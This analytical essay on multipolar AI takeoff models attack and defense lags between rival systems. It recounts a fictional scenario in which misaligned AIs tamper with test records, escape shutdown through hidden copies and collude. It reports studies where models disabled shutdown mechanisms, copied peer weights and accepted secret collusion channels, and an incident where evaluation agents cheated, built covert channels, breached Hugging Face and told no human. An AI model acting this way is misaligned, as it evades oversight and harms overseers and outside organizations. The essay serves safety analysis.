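Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax four of their assumptions. If the leader can choose whether to attack, it will compare attacking with leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at 1, peace at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4, attacking is worthwhile when its chance of victory is above one in six. If a failed attack is worth 0 because other systems would punish it severely, the chance has to be above one in two. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of victory is enough. The follower will almost always defend, since being disempowered is much worse than wasting some effort.

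Even if either system can attack or defend, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect the leader to attack and the follower to defend in most cases. If the follower attacks while the leader defends, the follower wins only if attack time plus lag is less than defense time. Attacking also leaves the follower exposed if the leader attacks too.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both systems more cautious. A system might know that the gap is six months but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind. It would then be less confident that an attack would succeed and have more reason to prepare a defense. Extra rivals also discourage attacks, because the leader has to defeat all of them to rule alone. If it had a 90% chance of defeating each of three rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 73% chance of defeating all three.

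Scarce resources can help the follower too. In one example, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by a day. If scarcity makes both attack and defense take 50% longer, the follower's defense is ready on day 126, before the attack finishes on day 150.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems to one, so they recommend measures that help both systems survive. But several surviving systems could still leave people powerless if they are misaligned. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates this with chimpanzees, which have lost power to humans even though no single human rules the world. We therefore also need to ask which systems are well-aligned.

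### How the lag selects the rule

Suppose one system is misaligned and attacks as soon as it can, while the other is well-aligned and only defends. Suppose people are safe whenever the well-aligned system finishes its defense in time. If the well-aligned system leads, it protects people when defense time is less than attack time plus the lag. If it follows, it protects them when defense time plus the lag is less than attack time.

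Each aggregation rule then holds under a different condition:

| Condition | Does a well-aligned leader succeed? | Does a well-aligned follower succeed? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense is faster than attack by more than the lag | Yes | Yes | Best shot |
| Attack is faster than defense by more than the lag | No | No | Weakest link |
| The lag is longer than the difference between attack and defense times | Yes | No | Winner-take-all |

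This is a consequence of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequalities and the extra assumptions above, and they don't draw it themselves.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days on average and defense takes 8, each with a standard deviation of 3 days, and the lag is known exactly. In a near-tie with a lag of 1 day, the lag and defense together take 9 days on average, one less than the attack. The difference between these two times has a standard deviation of about 4.2 days, so a misaligned leader wins with probability 0.41. With a lag of 30 days, it is almost certain to win.

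| Lag | Misaligned leader defeats well-aligned follower | Misaligned follower defeats well-aligned leader | Gain in safety from having the second system, if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.32 | 0.32 | 5.8 points |
| 1 day | 0.41 | 0.24 | 5.7 points |
| 5 days | 0.76 | 0.05 | 3.0 points |
| 30 days | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column compares two systems with one, using the earlier rule that a second system helps if the two containment probabilities add up to more than 1. Here they do, because defense is usually faster than attack. If attack were usually faster, the second system would do harm at short lags. At a lag of 30 days, the second system makes almost no difference in either case, because everyone's safety equals the leader's. A long lag therefore produces the winner-take-all rule, and the weakest-link and best-shot rules can apply only when the lag is short.

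How much a lead matters depends on how long attacks and defenses take. If an attack takes 100 days on average and a defense 80, each with a standard deviation of 30 days, a misaligned leader with a 30-day lead wins only 59% of the time. The current gaps between the leading developers, from a few weeks to a few months, would be decisive if one system could disable another in days, but would matter much less if the attacker first needed years to acquire factories and allies.

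### Turning days into strength

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a finished defense stops any attack, even one by a far stronger system, so relative strength has no direct effect. Nick Bostrom's best-known example of a decisive lead, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, does depend on relative strength. Two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each project progresses slowly for nine months, until its system reaches a crossover point and begins to drive most of its own improvement. It then needs only three more months. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, and the follower reaches the crossover in month 15.

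In the simple model, the shape of the takeoff would not matter, because it doesn't change the lag, attack time or defense time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability, and they leave open which assumption is better.

If capability doubles at a steady rate, a lag translates into a ratio:

capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

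| Lag | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 2 | about 20 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 8 | about 7,400 |

Economists who study conflict often turn such ratios into chances of victory. One formula, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply to the computing power each side spends on the conflict, gives the leader a chance of C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ). C₁ and C₂ could instead stand for the sides' capabilities. The exponent m measures how much an advantage matters. If m is 1, a 30-day lead gives the leader a 54% chance of winning when capability doubles every 120 days, 67% when it doubles every 30 days, and 95% when it doubles every 7 days. If m is 2, the chances are 59%, 80% and over 99%. Nobody has estimated m for a contest between AI systems.

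The ratio between the two systems' capabilities also helps to assess the dominance doctrine. If both systems double in capability every 30 days, a leader that is 30 days ahead remains twice as capable, even though the absolute gap grows. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, so AI taking over the research isn't enough by itself to make a small lead insurmountable.

### How fast research could accelerate

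In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined when that would happen. They point out that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because new ideas become harder to find and experiments may still have to wait for computing power. Their test is whether better AI speeds up research enough to overcome these obstacles without growth in outside inputs, such as staff or chips.

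By one estimate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been around 9% per point, though it appears to be increasing. This is a rough calculation based on how much faster engineers are reported to work with AI. AI companies have not published some of the most useful figures, such as how much they spend running AI systems that do research.

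Existing estimates of progress also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3.5 a year, and another that it falls by a factor of 10. At those rates, efficiency doubles about every 200 or 110 days, so a 30-day lead currently amounts to an efficiency gain of 11% to 21%. If efficiency doubled every 30 days, it would improve roughly 4,600-fold in a year. It is hard to imagine it doubling every 7 days for more than a few weeks.

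A short burst is easier to believe. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could cause "growth spurts". For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. If a leader improved tenfold during a spurt and then stalled, its large advantage might last only a month, because a follower 30 days behind could go through the same spurt. That advantage might not help the leader in a fight, because a system could improve quickly at well-defined tasks like making algorithms more efficient without improving as much at persuasion, strategy or biology.

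The time it takes to build each new system may also limit how fast a lead grows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number R that compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. Small advantages grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. More computing power can make them grow faster, but only up to a limit set by the development cycle, which is the time before an improvement shows up in a successor that can itself do research. If R is 2 and the cycle lasts 90 days, an advantage can double at most once every 90 days. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a leader that was 1.2 times as capable as its rival would be 1.44 times as capable after the advantage doubled.

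Burtsev also found that several laboratories can have a self-amplifying takeoff together even if none could have one alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to a further gain there 0.7 times as large. Through publications, staff who change jobs and shared tools, it also gives the rival a gain 0.4 times as large. The two gains add up to 1.1, so progress amplifies, but they differ by only 0.3, so the gap between the laboratories closes. If each kept its work secret and had an R of 1.1 by itself, the gap would grow, so secrecy could turn a parallel takeoff into a race with a clear winner.

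Other forecasts allow for much faster change. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* considers a vast improvement in capabilities over months to years, mostly from using existing chips more efficiently. But such forecasts depend heavily on judgment. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers look better supported than they were.

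### When the follower has more chips

Developers can also differ in computing power, which may offset a lag, but less so in a faster takeoff, where timing matters more. If a system's strength is proportional to its efficiency multiplied by its computing power, a follower with three times the leader's computing power can make up for a lag of 190 days when efficiency doubles every 120 days. The same advantage makes up for 48 days when efficiency doubles every 30 days, and only 11 when it doubles every 7 days.

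The follower could also use its chips to speed up its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. Suppose a leader doubles its capability every 120 days, and a follower 30 days behind doubles its own every 96 days because it can run more experiments. The follower would catch up in 120 days.

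Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one company or country. One that also needed better chips and more factories to make them would spread power across many countries and industries. In the second case, a laboratory with a small lead in software would still depend on many other organizations, each of which could slow it down.

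### What a well-aligned leader can do with its lead

A misaligned leader can use its whole lead to attack. If it is 30 days ahead and an attack takes 10 days, it finishes 20 days before a well-aligned follower can begin its defense. A well-aligned leader is unlikely to have permission to attack its rivals, so its lead mainly gives it time to prepare.

The time it can spare for safety checks is

attack time + lag − defense time

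With an attack time of 10 days, a lead of 30 days and a defense time of 8 days, the leader has 32 days to spare. But eight days might only be enough for the system to secure its own computers. If protecting people as well takes 60 days, the leader is 20 days short even if it does no checks. Any lead under 50 days then leaves people exposed, and the weakest-link rule holds even though the well-aligned system came first.

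Safety checks can also use up a lead quickly. If a developer produces ten new models during a takeoff and tests each for three days, the tests take 30 days. A developer that devotes a fifth of its time to checks, while its rival does none, loses a 30-day lead after 150 days. The same delay matters more in a faster takeoff. A three-day pause lets a rival improve by about 2% if capability doubles every 120 days, but by 35% if it doubles every 7. Better tools could shorten the checks, but any part that requires people to read and think would be hard to speed up enough to keep pace with the takeoff.

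A leader that skipped safety checks would keep its lead, but if its system then turned out to be misaligned, the follower would have less time to respond.

Alignment may also slow the system itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an "alignment tax", the possibility that the constraints on an aligned system make it slightly less capable. If such a system works at 80% of normal speed, a defense that would have taken 8 days takes 10. In the near-tie example, the attack also takes 10 days, so if neither system is ahead, the chance that the defense is ready in time falls from 68% to 50%.

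*Against racing to AGI* points out that theft of the model's weights could eliminate the lead if the thieves are skilled enough to run and improve the model. Developers probably won't be able to rule this out soon.

Preparing defenses before the takeoff, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend, could be more valuable than extending the lead by a few days. If people had already done 45 of the 60 days' work in the example, a well-aligned leader would need a lead of only 5 days instead of 50. This preparation would help whichever developer turned out to be ahead.

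## Alliances, bargains and wars among the systems

Powerful AI systems could ally with each other, bargain, or wage a long war that nobody wins, instead of fighting until one side wins. The weakest-link and best-shot rules leave out these possibilities because they treat each system as separate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when systems with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when systems cooperate when people don't want them to, such as competing pricing programs that all keep prices high.

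Poor coordination makes the best-shot rule less reliable. Suppose two well-aligned systems can each guard 25 of 50 targets. They can cover all 50 by dividing the list between them, but if each independently picks 25 at random, they leave an average of 12.5 unguarded.

Conflict can make people less safe than either rule implies, because well-aligned systems may do the damage themselves while fighting for different owners.

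Collusion can turn a best-shot world into a weakest-link one. Suppose a well-aligned system has a strength of 3 and two misaligned systems have a strength of 2 each. The well-aligned system can probably contain either of the others alone, but together they are stronger. Collusion matters less if the weakest-link rule already holds, since one misaligned system is then enough to make the world unsafe.

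### A near-tie that ends in a deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which misaligned systems collude and then bargain. At the start of 2027, the American company OpenBrain leads two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by one month. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

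NeuroMorph releases a system that removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. The company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's safety research to build Elara-3, which is well-aligned. OpenBrain devotes only 3% to safety and builds Agent-4, which is misaligned and knows it must work against its developers to achieve its goals.

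Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover this, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent tells its own system, Deep-1, to study the copy. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two systems form a secret alliance. They mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's research, so that each depends on the other and can't easily betray it.

A leaked memo about Agent-4 leads the US president to order Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Within a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Agent-4 is misaligned, and Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident of this. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human experts find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders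 OpenBrain to shut it down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

Agent-4 survives because it has copies of itself hidden on servers around the world. It publishes its weights and offers help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen begin to use it, and it gains influence over their weapons. It also helps terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because the United States has more computing power.

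In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data center, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a world war, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

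The three systems design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. By the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The White House knows about the division of space, but other governments think they have signed only an arms control treaty. China's government later falls when the systems it trusted betray it. Humanity flourishes and settles other planets, but it permanently loses three quarters of space.

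In the story, people survive because they have one strong, well-aligned system, but they lose a great deal because the misaligned systems can threaten them. This outcome falls between the catastrophe expected under the weakest-link rule and the complete safety expected under the best-shot rule.

Three quarters of space is a surprisingly large share to give the misaligned systems when people would probably win a war against them. If losing a war is worth nothing to these systems, a 10% chance of victory is worth a tenth of space to them, so they should accept any larger share. They get three quarters because war would hurt people much more than it would hurt them. Someone who values a quarter of space 95% as much as all of it would prefer the deal to a 90% chance of winning everything, even before counting the people a war would kill. Elara-3 might still have held out for more.

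### What the ending depends on

The scenario builds on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same organization, with two main changes. OpenBrain's rivals are closer behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Some smaller assumptions also help people. Alignment is easier than most of the AI Futures team expects, the US government reacts fairly competently, and inspectors can recognize Agent-4 when it runs on someone's servers. People can check what chips are doing only because they had invested in ways to do so beforehand.

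The author also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he often sees similar events in the organization's tabletop exercises. One reader doubted that four hospital deaths would change public policy and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths.

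A scenario like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the events will happen. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of going as described, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. The tabletop exercises add little independent support, since the same organization runs them.

The "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* contains a similar bargain. In that version, OpenBrain has no close American rival, shuts down Agent-4 without a fight, and builds a safer successor, which negotiates with a misaligned Chinese system. The two systems design a Consensus-1 that prioritizes enforcing their treaty over any later orders or retraining. The newer scenario's author was surprised to end up so close to this. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many countries, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know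 whether the similarity reflects something real or his own lack of imagination.

In both versions, the bargain replaces a balance between several systems with one system that nobody can overrule. From then on, everyone is only as safe as Consensus-1 is, much as under the winner-take-all rule. In the newer scenario, even the systems that design Consensus-1 aren't entirely confident that it has the goals they agreed on.

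### Why rivals might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still doubt that rival AGIs would reach one, for two reasons they take from the political scientist James Fearon.

Private information can prevent a deal that would avoid war. Suppose a war would do each side damage worth 5% of what they are fighting over. If both agree that the leader has a 60% chance of winning, the leader will accept any share above 55% and the follower any share above 35%, so they can agree on a split. If each side instead thinks its own chance is 60%, both demand more than 55% and no split is possible. They can't solve this just by telling each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to exaggerate.

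The other reason is that neither side may be able to commit to a deal. A follower could give up some resources in return for peace, but this would strengthen the leader and make a later attack more tempting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the follower therefore has no reason to make concessions, unless the leader would gain enough from continued trade to keep its word.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between AI systems and people. An AI system's capabilities are hard to measure and its internal workings are hard to understand, and people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same information.

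In the AI Futures scenario, governments enforce the deal until Consensus-1 is ready by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cutting the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, and using mass surveillance to look for hidden laboratories. People have less protection than the AI systems do because they can't tell whether a far more intelligent system's promise is honest.

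### Whether misaligned systems would side with each other

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that a world with many superintelligent systems would tend to end with the systems cooperating with each other and excluding people. Systems with different goals can all do better by dividing the gains than by fighting. If they can reason reliably about each other's code, each can verify that the others will keep their promises. People can't do this, so they can't join the agreement on equal terms. Having one misaligned system check another's work wouldn't help either, because the system being checked could promise the checker a share of the gains.

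The engineer Eric Drexler took the opposite view in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). He thinks collusion depends on conditions that developers can prevent. Developers can use systems that differ in their training and knowledge, give each a limited task, restrict what it remembers and whom it can contact, and have some systems criticize the work of others. A system trying to conspire would then have trouble identifying which others would join it.

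If a plot needs five systems to stay silent, and each independently does so 70% of the time, the plot stays secret only 17% of the time. The weakest-link rule helps people here, because a single informer can expose everyone. But if the five systems are copies that always make the same choice, the plot stays secret 70% of the time.

Drexler's precautions are easier to apply inside one company than in a parallel takeoff, where no developer controls what its rivals' systems know or whom they contact. Yudkowsky's argument requires systems to verify each other's promises, which nobody can do with today's neural networks. Misaligned systems may therefore be dangerous for a period while still having good reason to distrust each other. During that period, developers could offer rewards to any system that reports another.

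### Do current models protect each other?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI model from being shut down. In some tests, a model had to score another model's answers, knowing that a low score would lead to its shutdown. In others, it had to clear out a server that held the other model's weights. Nobody asked it to protect the other model, and it learned only that the other model existed and how well the two had worked together.

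All eight models sometimes protected the other model, even when it had been uncooperative. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly model in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and once changed a file's date to make it qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score because the overseers know about it.

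Knowing of another model can also make a model protect itself more. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which covers four models, Gemini 3 Flash resisted its own shutdown 2% of the time when it knew of no other model and 83% of the time when it knew of one. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 43%.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models with 50 trials per condition, mostly found the same pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI that faced shutdown with a human employee who faced dismissal. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how often the model protected the human and the AI. The models may therefore be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, rather than loyal to other AIs in particular.

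This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns systems that cooperate because they expect to gain. It is more worrying for plans in which AI systems test each other, since a lenient examiner is unreliable whatever its motive. For example, an examiner that would catch 80% of misaligned systems if it graded honestly would catch only 40% if it falsified half of its failing grades.

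Two other studies tested collusion for gain. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage in four-player games. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The models were told that this was unfair to the other players, and they were free to decline. Ten of the twelve accepted at least 98% of the time.

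Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the tools. When Zeng and Rudzicz described them neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude had also refused tools that were available to every player, so its refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

Even so, those refusals prevented many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, so only 3% of its attempted alliances formed. One reliable system could therefore obstruct collusion among less reliable ones if they approach it. Claude had no opportunity to warn the other players in the experiment, so we don't know whether it would have.

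The instruction to maximize points and survival explains part of the behavior. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients. They gave two members of each team a private channel and no instruction to collude. Across nineteen models, they found signs of collusion in both messages and actions. But in one message they give as an example, an agent merely says which job it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Models also often planned to collude but didn't follow through. Monitors that read only messages would raise false alarms in such cases, while monitors that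 look only at actions might miss a plot until it succeeded.

### A place for people in a coalition

The friendly minority in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment could gain influence through coalitions only if other systems needed its help. Suppose three blocs hold 40%, 35% and 25% of power, and any two can defeat the third. People and their well-aligned systems are the smallest bloc, but the other two need a partner just as much as they do, so people can bargain for protection. People lose this influence if one of the misaligned blocs grows to 55% and no longer needs a partner, or if the two misaligned blocs always prefer each other as partners.

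Millidge also expects coalitions among AI systems to prevent any one system from dominating, but he warns that the systems may fail to coordinate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans (2023)* recommends helping AI systems form a "Leviathan", an alliance whose members give up some power in return for protection against selfish systems. The model is groups of people who have banded together to restrain domineering individuals.

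Such an alliance protects people only if its members want it to. Misaligned systems could use it to keep the peace among themselves while taking everything from people. People have the most to offer an AI ally while machines still depend on human work, so they would be wise to negotiate early and secure terms that will still hold when their work is no longer needed.

### When every system obeys its owner

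Both rules imply that everyone is safe if every system is well-aligned. But Hammond and colleagues point out that systems aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd describes how the spread of AGI could end in disaster. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values and partly because the people in charge like power. The first owner probably won't prevent others from building AGIs, since in a fairly slow takeoff that would be difficult and could lead to nuclear war. More and more people would then control systems that can improve themselves. Eventually someone might order one to build hidden factories and launch a surprise attack.

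Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Many owners would probably prefer peace to a bloody victory but might still attack out of fear. Suppose an owner values peace at 1, a successful first strike at 0.7 and being struck first at 0. Attacking is the better choice if the owner thinks the other side is more than 30% likely to attack. An owner who values victory above peace will attack even without that fear.

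Safety would then depend on the least peaceful owner instead of the least aligned system. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chances of lasting peace are as follows.

| Number of owners | No attack in 10 years | No attack in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 4 | 67% | 13% |
| 9 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 13% | less than 0.01% |

Herd similarly thinks that people could survive with a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. He notes that the nuclear standoff has lasted so far with only nine participants. He hopes the first people to control an AGI will recognize the danger, agree to a worldwide halt on building more, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the halt. A few owners with similar values could also enforce it together.

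Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them control over the rest. This could work while AI development depends on large data centers that rivals can find and damage. It would be less effective against Herd's hidden factories. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its project or attack first.

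Before a takeoff, developers could reduce the danger by agreeing on how their systems will share information, settle disputes and verify promises. They could also build one system together, which would remove the risk of war between their systems but make everyone depend on a single attempt at alignment.

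## What incidents and cyber defense show so far

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take over the world, so neither the weakest-link rule nor the best-shot rule has faced a direct test. The closest evidence comes from several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke into real organizations' computers without permission. In the largest, hundreds of agents formed an alliance of the kind that Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed about, though nearly all of them were copies of one model. (An agent here is one running copy of a model, working on a task of its own.)

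### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it relied on isolated computers to keep the agents off the internet.

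Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other. When agents couldn't succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they all shared an internal server for installing software and began leaving each other messages on it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and free use of its models, but did not pay them.

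OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the software that graded their exercises worked. They believed it would check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board.

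The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or published software. That limited the harm, since a hidden change to any of these could have reached many other organizations.

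About 95% of the 700 agents were copies of a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the urn comparison, the swarm therefore counts as at most two draws, both from the same developer, rather than 700 separate failures of alignment.

### Nobody told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all the records of the 700 agents in the conspiracy for any that thought about warning a person. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried, although a conspiracy that large ought to be fragile if any one member can expose it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others thought they had no way to reach anyone, but didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board.

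If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all would stay silent was about six in a million. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of silence was 30%. Either the agents were extremely unlikely to report each other, or copies of the same model nearly always made the same choice. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. Once that failed, it had neither of Drexler's main safeguards against collusion, which are varied training and restricted contact.

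The agents stayed silent even though many of them noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their exercise, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it should use a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first obeyed.

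Objections like these changed the details of the attack but did little to slow it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% joined in. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Contact with misbehaving agents may therefore have made the others behave worse. Neither aggregation rule includes this danger, because both take the number of well-aligned systems as given.

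Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding among the agents, whereas people in economists' models of public goods tend to leave the work to someone else. Some agents ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, to learn something useful to the rest. Other agents recruited them for this and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

OpenAI thinks its training explains much of this cooperation. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was unavailable. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common as training went on. Developers who train their systems to cooperate, as most would want to in a takeoff, could unintentionally produce the same habit.

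### Four warnings and a lucky break

OpenAI could have ended this earlier. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared server, and the investigation the next day showed that the agents had gained administrator control over it.

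This time OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July the new agents had set up another message board and used a different flaw to reach the internet. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

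A fourth warning, on 19 July, led OpenAI to shut the activity down. In the earlier 32-step example, a 10% chance of detection per step gave defenders a 97% chance of catching the attacker. If warnings are ignored so often that only one detection in four leads somebody to stop the attack, the chance of stopping it falls to 56%.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems first. It uses a language model to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the break-in. By then, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, which they gained within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at around 16:00 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC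 on Monday, 13 July.

The agents had extensive control after 13 hours, and Hugging Face removed them after about 46. In the roughly 33 hours between, the agents could probably have done far more damage than they did. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. When Hugging Face shut the agents out the next day, it faced a much smaller group that had already lost these coordinators.

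To shut the agents out, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, closed the flaws they had used and rebuilt the affected machines. It also contacted the cloud computing company Modal, because the agents had been working from a machine that one of Modal's customers rented. None of this required a more powerful AI system than the attackers had.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the internet, OpenAI was investigating the alert from the day before when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

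On the last of those days, the agents went back to attacking OpenAI. Agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared server. One system's failure can evidently make the next system more dangerous, even if the developer has stopped the first.

### Which models helped the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The model helped it reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the attack records never left its systems.

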